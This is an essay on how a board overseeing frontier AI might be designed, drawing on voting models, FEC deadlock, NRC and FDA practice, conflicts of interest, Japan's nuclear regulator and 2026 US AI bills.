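Now suppose a change needs four votes. To tighten a rule, the members at 5, 8 and 9 need one more vote. The easiest member to persuade is the one at 2, who will agree only if the existing rule is below 2. To loosen a rule, the members at 1, 2 and 5 need the member at 8, who will agree only if the existing rule is above 8. Any existing rule between 2 and 8 therefore stays. A rule at 3 would survive even though three of the five members want it stricter.

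More generally, if *n* members stand in order from loosest to strictest and a change needs *k* votes (more than half), the blocked zone runs from member *n* − *k* + 1 to member *k*. For six members at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 who need four votes, it runs from the third member, at 3, to the fourth, at 7. If each camp moves one point further out, the zone widens to run from 2 to 8. Only the innermost member of each camp matters here, so the members at 1 and 9 could move to 0 and 10 without changing the zone.

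In *Pivotal Politics*, the political scientist Keith Krehbiel applies similar reasoning to Congress. He argues that the decisive vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, so gridlock is common even when one party controls both Congress and the White House. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on his theory, when policy does move, it often moves a long way.

The same can happen on a board. Suppose the existing rule is at 0 and the member at 9 writes a proposal that the others can only accept or reject. If three votes are enough, a proposal at 9 can pass, because the member at 5 is closer to 9 than to 0. If four votes are required, the member at 2 must also agree and will accept nothing stricter than 4. A high threshold therefore protects against a chair or faction with extreme views, but it also leaves in place many rules that a majority dislikes.

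A frozen rule may also weaken as AI changes. Suppose the board requires tests only for models that cost more than a set amount to train. As training gets cheaper, increasingly capable models fall below that amount and are exempt, so the rule slides from 5 towards 3 without a vote. A board that needs four votes could not correct this until the rule had fallen below 2.

The model leaves out bargaining. Members' views on AI can't all be placed on a single line, and a member who cares mostly about open weights might trade their vote on testing for another member's vote on model releases. Such trades can let a board make changes where the model predicts none.

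### The Federal Election Commission's record

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats. At most three members may come from one party, and four must agree before it can act. Congress chose this design in the 1970s to guard against partisan enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Bradley Smith, a former commissioner who defends the design, collected several measures of deadlock for a House committee. The table comes from Smith (2019), in *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission*. Its measures are not strictly comparable.

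| Period | Measure | Share deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1999 | Commission votes | 2.6% |
| 1996–2006 | Votes on enforcement | 2.8% |
| July 2008 to June 2009 | Enforcement matters | 13% |
| 2013 | Votes on proposed enforcement actions | 22.5% |
| 2014 | Enforcement matters | 24.4% |
| 2016 | Enforcement matters | 30% |

The last figure came from the office of Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner. Three of her Republican colleagues put the rate for the first part of 2016 at 14%. Ravel replied that they had included trivial votes, such as those approving meeting minutes.

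The share of cases with a deadlock in 2018 depends heavily on which cases are counted. In 59% of the cases that commissioners discussed in closed session, there was at least one vote in which neither side reached four votes. Including cases that commissioners settled by written ballot without discussion lowers the share to 26%, and also including routine fines and cases that went to dispute resolution lowers it to 15%.

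Smith prefers the lowest figure. He points out that a tie on a preliminary question, such as the size of a fine, may lead to a compromise that settles the case. This is a fair objection to the 59% figure, but the 15% figure probably understates deadlock, because routine fines are weak evidence of whether the commission can decide a disputed case. None of these figures includes cases that members never put to a vote because they expected a tie.

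The rise in deadlocks is harder to dispute. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the commission deadlocked on 1% of 2,600 enforcement votes in the four years ending in 2007, and on more than 13% of 760 votes in the next four years. Ties rose from about 26 to about 100, even though the number of votes fell by more than two-thirds.

The FEC's voting rule was the same in both periods, so the even split alone cannot explain the increase. Smith concludes from the low early rates that the design does not make deadlock inevitable. He is right, but Congress cannot know how far apart the parties will be twenty years after it sets up a board. In the model, a board split three against three works tolerably well when the two sides' views are close, and much worse when they are far apart.

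Smith also argues that ties prevent abuse. If a 3–2 majority could punish the other party's candidates, the losers would have good reason to doubt the verdict. This argument is strong when an agency regulates the parties themselves, but it applies less to a board that oversees AI companies, although some of those companies finance rival political networks.

*How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (AllSides, 2024) reports that after more than a decade of frequent ties, one Democrat began to vote with the three Republicans to loosen limits on political money. In the model, the same thing can happen if the existing rule is at 5 and the member at 7 moves to 4. The blocked zone then shrinks from 3–7 to 3–4, and the board can loosen the rule. An industry that already has the support of three members of such a board needs to win over only one more.

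Empty seats later stopped the commission altogether. It lost its quorum of four in spring 2025, after two Republicans resigned and Trump fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub. A third Republican left five months later. By December 2026 the two remaining members, both Democrats, had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

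On 7 December the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees who would restore the quorum. The commission would then have only four members and would need all four votes to act, so any one member could block a case. If an industry has a one-in-five chance of winning over each member, as assumed earlier, it could block a full board of six 10% of the time and a board of four 59% of the time.

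### What happens if the board decides nothing

Whom a deadlock helps depends on the default outcome. At the FEC, a case does not go forward if the vote is tied, so deadlock helps the accused, while at other agencies it hurts the companies they regulate.

If the FDA does nothing, a new drug stays off the market. Under a notice period, a company tells the regulator about a product and may release it when the time runs out unless the regulator objects. Review periods in AI bills could work either way, depending on whether the law allows release when the regulator has not acted by the deadline.

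| Constituency | If inaction blocks a release | If inaction permits a release |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with a new model ready | Loses sales while it waits | Gains, because it can release the model without conditions |
| Lab whose leading model is already on sale | Gains, because rivals' new models have to wait | Loses that protection |
| Open-source developers and start-ups | Lose, because few can afford a long delay | Gain |
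| Safety researchers | Gain time, though existing models remain in use | Lose the chance to stop a dangerous release |
| Advocates of rapid development | Lose | Gain |

A lab has reason to want quick decisions from the board shortly before its own launch and slow ones shortly before a rival's, so two labs can want opposite things from the same board, and a lab can change sides within months. Any group that benefits from deadlock has reason to encourage it, for example by lobbying senators to leave a seat empty.

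The default also affects the board's decisions when it is not deadlocked. Suppose the five members are setting the conditions for releasing one model, and their positions are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 (no conditions) to 10 (no release). They can keep voting on new proposals until no further change can win enough votes.

| Votes needed | Result if inaction blocks (start at 10) | Result if inaction permits (start at 0) |
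|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | Between 6 and 8 | Between 2 and 4 |

In the second row, a board that starts from a ban needs the vote of the member at 8, who would rather keep the ban than accept anything below 6. A board that starts from free release needs the vote of the member at 2, who would rather have no conditions than accept anything above 4. The same five people therefore set strict conditions if the law's default is a ban and loose ones if it is free release, and the default matters more when a decision needs more votes.

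Congress could choose a middle default: if the board missed its deadline, the company could release the AI model only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June 2026. In the voting model, a default of 5 lies inside the blocked zone of a board that needs four votes, so the board would not change it. Congress would have made most of the decision, which is risky if the safest middle option varies from one AI model to the next.

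Different decisions could require different numbers of votes. Three votes might be enough to delay a release for a month, with four needed to ban it permanently. A narrow majority could then respond to an alarming test result, but could not keep a product off the market for years.

### The chair's power over agenda, staff and emergencies

The chair of a commission has one vote, like every other member, but usually also manages the staff and sets the agenda. At the NRC, these powers led to open conflict in 2011.

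Congress originally gave the five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission equal authority and full access to information. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, reviewers concluded that nobody was accountable for running the agency and recommended a single head. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter and Congress kept the commission but gave its chair more power. The chair was already the principal executive officer, supervising staff and spending the budget within the commission's policies. The 1980 plan strengthened that role and put the agency's top staff manager under the chair's supervision. In an emergency at a licensed plant, the chair may act without consulting the other commissioners. *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011), a report by the Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, recounts that one commissioner warned at the time that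 this would cause "friction and distrust".

Gregory Jaczko, a Democrat, became chair in 2009. He had worked for Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, who opposed a plan to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in his state. In 2010 the Energy Department asked to withdraw its licence application for the site, but an NRC licensing board refused. That October, before Congress had passed a new budget, Jaczko used a budget memo to make the NRC's staff stop work on their safety evaluation of the site.

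A majority of the commissioners disagreed with the order to stop. One proposed telling the staff to continue, but two others did not vote, so the proposal failed. The agency's inspector general, Hubert Bell, described these events at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, published as *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012).

Jaczko's intervention changed the default outcome. Commissioners who wanted the review to continue had previously not needed to act, but now they needed a majority to restart it.

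The commissioners also had to decide whether the department could withdraw its application. They had cast their votes by the end of October 2010, but the result was still not final in June 2011. Bell found that the commission normally finalised such a ruling only after every member had agreed on the text of the order. This custom gave each member a veto that the law did not provide.

Bell concluded that Jaczko had acted within his authority but had not been forthcoming with his colleagues about his plans. Jaczko stressed the first finding in *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*. Henry Waxman, a senior Democrat on the House committee, noted that Congress had since provided $10 million to close the Yucca Mountain programme.

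The conflict widened after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. The other four commissioners, two of them Democrats, wrote to the White House that Jaczko had bullied career staff. The NRC's inspector general later identified more than 15 examples of behaviour that discouraged open discussion (*Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2012). Jaczko had also told a senior official to remove the managers' views from a paper on the lessons of Fukushima. The commissioners eventually got that information by other routes.

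The inspector general rejected the most serious charge, that Jaczko had exceeded his authority in responding to Fukushima. But the law did not require a chair to declare that he was using emergency powers, and Jaczko gave no clear answer when asked. His colleagues therefore could not be sure what he had to report to them. Jaczko denied any wrongdoing. In May 2012 he announced that he would resign once the Senate had confirmed a successor (Dalton, 2012, *Jaczko Did Not Exceed Authority On Fukushima Accident, Report Concludes*).

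Jaczko's personality was part of the problem, since most chairs had used the same powers with little controversy. But Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC in the late 1990s, also clashed with her colleagues over those powers. A party limit could not have helped, because Jaczko's critics included members of his own party.

An AI board would need someone who could act as quickly as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic. Congress could let the chair suspend a release alone, if the chair declares the emergency in writing and the suspension lapses after, say, 14 days unless the board extends it. A deadlock would then end the suspension. Congress could also require staff to send test results and recommendations to all members at the same time, so that the chair could not edit them first.

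### Advisory votes at the FDA

An advisory committee cannot deadlock the agency it advises, because the agency can decide without it. The FDA usually agrees with its drug advisory committees. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of these committees between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 88% of the 298 cases where they could compare the two.

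| Committee's vote on a new drug | Drugs | FDA had approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| Against approval | 60 | 20 (33%) |

Some agreement would occur by chance, because both the committees and the FDA favour most drugs. If the FDA had approved the same share of drugs regardless of the votes, its decisions would still have matched them about 62% of the time. The actual match for new drugs was 88%, so the votes do predict decisions.

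Much of the FDA's apparent tendency to ignore negative votes far more often than positive ones arises more than a year after the vote. At one year, it had followed 85% of positive votes and 88% of negative ones. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, long enough for a company to produce new evidence. The FDA seldom asked the committee to review that evidence before approving the drug.

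Other studies found similar levels of agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85% agreement across 88 meetings. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA went against the advice 22% of the time. When the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA tended to be less willing to approve a product.

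High agreement does not prove that the committees have much influence. Advisers may persuade the FDA, or they may simply predict what it was going to do anyway. Daval and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the agency arranges a committee to favour the decision it wants. It has some opportunity, because half of the voting members in Chaudhry and colleagues' data were temporary members who joined for particular meetings. The majority view of the temporary members matched the FDA's decision slightly more often than that of the permanent ones, by 87.5% to 80.7%, but a gap that small could easily be chance. (Members' financial ties to drug companies are a separate concern.)

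In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although ten of the eleven committee members had voted against it. Several members resigned, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. One was Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, a co-author of the Daval study, who said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember. *Unwanted Advice* (2022) notes that the FDA used its accelerated approval programme, which lets it approve a drug on early signs of a likely benefit, before trials have confirmed that the drug helps patients.

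The committee could not stop the approval, but because its vote was public, doctors and patients could see that the FDA had overruled nearly all of its advisers. That hurts an agency that wants people to trust its decisions. An official under pressure from a company or a president may still be willing to overrule the advisers.

The agency can avoid that problem by not asking for a vote. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that it referred to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The high rate of agreement therefore covers a shrinking and possibly unusual group of drugs.

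Congress could give an advisory panel for frontier AI more influence by requiring the agency to consult it on every model above a stated level of capability. The panel would vote in public, and if the agency rejected its advice, the agency would have to explain why in writing before the release. The law would also need to specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the agency had to wait for the vote, a divided or empty panel could block a release, and the panel would no longer be purely advisory.

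## Money, careers and dependence on industry expertise

A board member can satisfy every rule about how seats are allocated and still own shares in a company the board oversees, hope to work there later, or be unable to check what the company tells the board. A limit on members from industry does not solve these problems, because a professor, a career official or a consumer advocate can have any of them.

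### Financial ties

The best evidence on financial ties to industry comes from the FDA's drug advisory committees, whose members disclose their interests before a meeting and then vote in public. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, most often investments or consulting fees. Members stayed away because of a conflict only about 1% of the time.

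The ties were weakly related to votes. At meetings where members disagreed and at least one had a tie, those with ties were 10% more likely than the others to vote for the drug. Excluding members with ties would have made the vote less favourable at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any result. But at a 2005 meeting outside the sample, on the painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

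Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from members who also had ties to its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a vote for the maker among members with a given tie to the odds among members with none. The odds are the probability of a vote for the maker divided by the probability of a vote against it. The last column of the table assumes that a member without ties has an even chance of voting for the maker.

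| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

The difference between 1 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences probably are not. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (*The Milbank Quarterly*, 2014) found that members who owned shares only in the maker, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to vote in its favour.

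A consultant who works for several rivals has less reason to please any one of them, which may explain the pattern. But companies also tend to hire advisers who already think well of their products, so these advisers may have held their opinions before they were paid. The data cannot separate these explanations. Lurie and colleagues found no clear effect of ties to the drug's own maker, but they had only 11 usable meetings for that test. They found that members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, and they suggest that a tie to any company may be a sign that someone views the industry more favorably.

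A board member who advises three frontier AI labs might judge one lab's model fairly. But if the board is deciding whether to require tests of every model, all three labs may want the same answer. The FDA studies covered votes on particular drugs, so they aren't evidence that ties to several companies are harmless when a board writes rules for a whole industry.

Later research has not settled how much members' ties affect their votes. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

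Patient and consumer representatives can also have indirect ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had money from the maker of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently. A frontier AI board with a public seat would still need to ask who funds the holder's organisation as well as who pays the holder.

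### Waivers and the shortage of experts without ties

Federal law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. The FDA can waive the bar if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member outweighs the conflict. It must publish the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with its reasons and the size of the interest. If someone has no disqualifying financial interest but might appear partial, for instance because of a close relationship with a company, the agency can authorise them to take part. It does not publish those authorisations.

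*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined how the FDA used these powers. The FDA issued 496 invitations for 17 meetings of committees that review opioids. These led to 15 recusals, in which a member stays out of a decision, seven authorisations and one waiver. The waiver went to a member whose shares in two competing firms were worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5% of the member's investments excluding property.

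Outsiders can count the waivers but cannot easily judge whether the FDA grants them consistently. In 2019 the agency withdrew a document that set out its ten-step decision procedure. By March 2026 it had not issued a replacement, though a law had required new guidance for more than 13 years.

The usual objection to stricter rules is that the people who know the most are also the people companies most want to hire. After Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007, the FDA struggled to recruit committee members, according to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*. Congress removed the cap in 2012. Lurie and colleagues cite a meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, which went ahead without a cardiologist partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

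The best answer to the objection comes from the same study, in which seven of the 16 committees kept the share of conflicted attendances at or below 20%. The FDA could apparently find enough independent experts in many fields. Independent cancer experts seem harder to find. From mid-2018 to September 2024, the FDA granted 24 waivers to members of its cancer drugs committee, more than to any other drug committee, and none to members of nine others. How strict a board's conflict-of-interest rules can be therefore depends on how many qualified people work outside the industry.

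### Jobs after office

People often move between a regulator and the firms it regulates, a pattern known as the revolving door. This could lead officials to go easy on a company that might hire them. But employers might prefer people who have shown they enforce the rules well, in which case the prospect of a job would make officials tougher.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

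SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages, but their cases did not differ in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was stronger among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

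But on some measures, enforcement was weaker when the future specialists worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff. In those settings, employers may value contacts more than skill in court.

The study covers only cases the SEC had already decided to bring. An official who wanted to help a future employer might do so earlier, by dropping an investigation, and the SEC does not publish data on people it investigated but did not charge. The study also leaves out rule-writing and senior leaders. ProMarket describes separate research that found the SEC increasingly fills senior management posts with people from the industry instead of promoting career officials.

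The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has a broader objection. It reported in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) that former SEC staff routinely help companies influence new rules, counter investigations and win exemptions. Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, cited an academic study as evidence that the revolving door does not weaken enforcement. POGO replied that such studies can miss gradual changes in an agency's culture (*Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*). That is plausible but hard to test. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

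Both sides could be right if officials behave differently when outsiders can see their work. A lawyer can impress defence firms by winning a hard case in court, but quietly closing a file impresses only the company that benefits. Researchers could test this by identifying the lawyers on closed investigations and tracing their later employers. The results would be consistent with each other if lawyers who left for defence firms had closed more files on those firms' clients but fought harder in the cases they filed.

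The SEC findings may not carry over well to frontier AI. The lawyers in the study moved to law firms, which serve many clients and so want skilled litigators. An AI tester's most likely next employer is one of the few labs whose models the tester has examined. A lab might admire someone who found a serious flaw in its model, but it has less reason to hire someone who persuaded the board to block the release. Publishing test reports under the testers' names would help, since good work would then attract other employers too. But it would also help a president identify staff whose findings he disliked.

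### Japan's nuclear regulators

A regulator can become dependent on an industry even if none of its staff own shares in that industry or want a job there. Before 2012, the agency that regulated Japan's reactors belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reports the findings of a parliamentary commission on the March 2011 disaster. The commission found that long-standing collusion between regulators and industry had created the conditions for an avoidable accident. It also linked regulatory capture to the regulators' lack of expertise. The regulators had put off new rules and let operators take safety measures voluntarily.

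A later private inquiry, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator gives the operator a list of tasks and the plant counts as safe once they are done. The inquiry contrasts this with the American approach of setting an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leaving the method to the operator. A regulator that sets objectives still depends on industry expertise, because it needs enough knowledge to judge whether an unfamiliar method will work.

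Japan replaced the old agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission. The prime minister appoints its members with the consent of both houses of parliament. The founding law, published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), bars people who work for nuclear companies or their associations from serving on the commission. It also requires the authority to publish rules on members' research donations from the industry.

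The government added stricter selection rules that July. They barred anyone who had worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years, or had personally received more than ¥500,000 from a single operator in any of those years, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*. The rules were not in the founding law and applied only to the commissioners. The Japan Times' *Nuke industry funded NRA's safety experts* (2012) reported that four of the six outside experts on the panel that drafted the new safety standards had each received between ¥3 million and more than ¥27 million from nuclear organisations over three or four years. The authority's secretariat said it had selected them according to the rules.

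Two years later parliament approved Satoru Tanaka, a professor who had done some work for the reactor builder Hitachi-GE and advised a research foundation supported by Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima plant. The Japan Times (2014) reported that one new commissioner had received more than ¥10 million in research funding from nuclear organisations over a decade, and that one of the two departing members was a fierce critic of the industry's safety practices. World Nuclear News' *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator* called Tanaka's appointment a break with the earlier approach and noted that the three-year rule had shrunk the pool of candidates. All 48 of Japan's reactors were still shut at the time. World Nuclear News partly blamed poor communication between the authority and the operators for the slow restarts, though careful reviews under new standards would also take time.

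Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority still borrows staff from industry. It had 1,064 employees in 2025, and the number on loan from private companies has risen since 2012, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. Some of the borrowed staff came from companies that the authority regulates and worked in its licensing departments. The rules forbid them to handle their own employer's business, but even a small share of borrowed staff can still matter if they know things that nobody else in the office knows.

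In 2026, Chubu Electric withdrew its applications to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after an independent committee found that workers had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate earthquake data for the regulator (World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026)). The manipulation had gone on for years, and the company's president and chairperson resigned, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The regulator needed either its own measurements or some way to check the company's. Rules about who may be a commissioner could not have prevented the manipulation.

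### Regulation paid for by the companies

Both the FDA and the NRC charge the companies they regulate. Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992, and their fees now cover more than half the cost of reviewing drugs. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, such as ten months to review a standard application. It negotiates these commitments with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

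A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not buy an approval. But the law authorizing the fees has to be renewed, and the agency would lose many of its reviewers if it lapsed, which gives the agency a reason to offer terms the industry likes. The review deadlines may also affect safety. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the cause would be the deadline rather than the fee, and Congress could also impose deadlines on an agency that taxpayers fund.

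The NRC has to recover nearly all its budget from fees, but Congress sets the budget, so companies have less to bargain over. The NRC bills applicants by the hour for reviews, which gives them a direct reason to complain about long ones.

Fees would be riskier for a frontier AI board because so few companies would pay them. A board that got 40% of its budget from one lab would have to cut staff if that lab failed or moved abroad. Congress could reduce the risk by collecting a levy through the Treasury and fixing the board's budget several years ahead. The companies would still pay for their own regulation, but the board would not need to negotiate with them.

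### Who knows how frontier AI works

Much of the expertise a board would need is inside AI companies. Stanford University's AI Index found that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. That figure is several years old and includes many people who could not test a frontier model. But only a few companies have trained frontier models, so experience with how these models behave during development is probably even more concentrated.

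Officials already move between government and AI companies in both directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before becoming head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the federal testing centre. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of capture, and a ban on moves in both directions would have prevented the government from hiring Christiano, one of its best-known safety researchers.

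Lab employees often receive much of their pay in shares. A researcher with $2 million in a lab's shares gains $100,000 if a favourable decision raises their value by 5%. The FDA adviser who received the waiver would have gained at most $2,500 from a 5% rise. Labs can also use shares to restrict what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

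The labs also control access to the models, because federal testing is voluntary and each company hires its own auditor. A lab can offer early access to a friendly tester it wants back and give a critic only a few days with a finished model.

A lab can mislead a board without falsifying anything if it chooses which results to submit. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test on each run. If the lab runs the test five times and submits only the best result, the chance that it can submit a pass rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The board could prevent this by requiring labs to register each test in advance and report every result, but it would need access to the lab's computer logs to enforce the rule.

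Research on capture in AI policy also points to control of information. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study published in 2024. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider, as a way for industry to shape policy. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine the management of information. These figures show what the experts worried about and do not measure how often capture happened.

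Later work is consistent with those worries but doesn't prove them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of the technology made some forms of regulation seem sensible and others unrealistic. Senators may have invited them because they knew the subject best, and dependence on industry expertise would normally start this way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's better information all make capture more likely in AI.

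Board members can also have financial ties to other industries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, health-care firms and other established groups. These groups could also try to steer a board. A disclosure rule that covered only ties to AI companies would miss a member who advises a hospital chain or a publisher with an interest in slowing AI down.

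### Cooling-off periods, divestment, recusal and public testers

| Remedy | Problem it reduces | Problem it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period before appointment | Loyalty to a recent employer | Shares, and hopes of going back | Knowledge goes out of date |
| Cooling-off period after office | Favours for a future employer | Shares, and reliance on company data | Fewer good applicants |
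| Divestment (selling the shares) | Personal gain from a decision | Friendships and future jobs | Unlisted shares are hard to sell |
| Recusal | A conflict over one company | Votes on rules for the whole industry | Lost votes and expertise |
| Publicly funded testing staff | Reliance on company data | The testers' own shares and job prospects | High pay and computing bills |

A cooling-off period that works for nuclear engineers could be too long for AI. If an AI board applied Japan's three-year bar in December 2026, it would exclude anyone who had worked at a lab since December 2023, when OpenAI's best public model was a version of GPT-4. A one-year bar before appointment seems more sensible, with a longer ban on handling cases that involve a member's former employer. Barring members from working for labs for a year or two after they leave the board would make it harder for a lab to reward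 a particular vote. The government could pay former members for part of that time, because otherwise the ban would mainly deter people without savings from serving.

For large shareholdings, divestment is better than a blind trust, because a member who has sold their shares no longer gains when the price rises. A blind trust, where someone else manages the investments, does not help much if the member knows that the trust holds shares in one lab and cannot easily sell them. A law could require labs to let appointees sell their shares before they take office. Federal law already allows some officials who have to sell assets to postpone the tax on their gains.

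Recusal does little harm on a large advisory committee but seriously weakens a board of five. In the earlier model, where an industry has a one-in-five chance of winning over each member, it can block a rule at a full board 6% of the time. If two members step aside and the rule still needs three votes, the chance rises to 49%. If the rule needs only a majority of the remaining members, the chance of blocking it is 10%, but the industry also has a 10% chance of getting a rule it wants. Congress could name substitutes in advance to fill the seats of recused members. It would be simpler to avoid appointing people who would often have to step aside.

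As the Hamaoka case shows, none of these rules would give a board its own evidence. To gather it, the board needs publicly paid testers with a legal right to examine models before release and enough computing power to repeat a lab's experiments. Congress has let the SEC pay more than the normal civil service scale, and an AI board would need at least that much freedom to set salaries, though they could hardly match the value of the shares that lab employees receive. The board could borrow a few specialists from the labs for technical help, as Japan does, but only if permanent staff chose the tests and wrote the findings.

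## The bodies proposed for frontier AI, put to the same tests

None of the main American bills of 2026 gives a board the power to stop a model's release. Senator Mark Warner's bill creates a board of officials and experts without that power. Three other bills let Commerce Department officials stop a release, with no board to vote on it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has sketched a commission that could stop a release itself. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would leave much of the oversight to a private body.

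Two other Senate efforts stalled in September. Talks involving Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came to a standstill, and Cruz blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board on 29 September, the day of the White House accord.

### Warner's Risk Board

In July Warner introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the standards institute NIST within 90 days of becoming law. Five officials would each choose one or more members: the directors of NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the secretaries of commerce and the Treasury. The commerce secretary would also appoint experts from outside government, some affiliated with AI developers and some not. None of the members would need Senate confirmation.

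The bill joins its criteria for outside experts with "and", so on a literal reading each expert would have to be both affiliated with a developer and unaffiliated with one. Warner presumably meant separate kinds of expert. Even on that reading, the bill sets no maximum size for the board and no ratio between the kinds, so a commerce secretary could appoint ten people from the labs and one critic without breaking any rule.

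Members serve terms of up to three years and can serve a second. They elect a chair for up to two years, write their own quorum rule and decide by a majority of those present and voting. If a member leaves early, the chair nominates a replacement from the same stakeholder category "to the extent practicable", and the board votes on the nominee. The officials who chose the first members therefore have no say in mid-term replacements.

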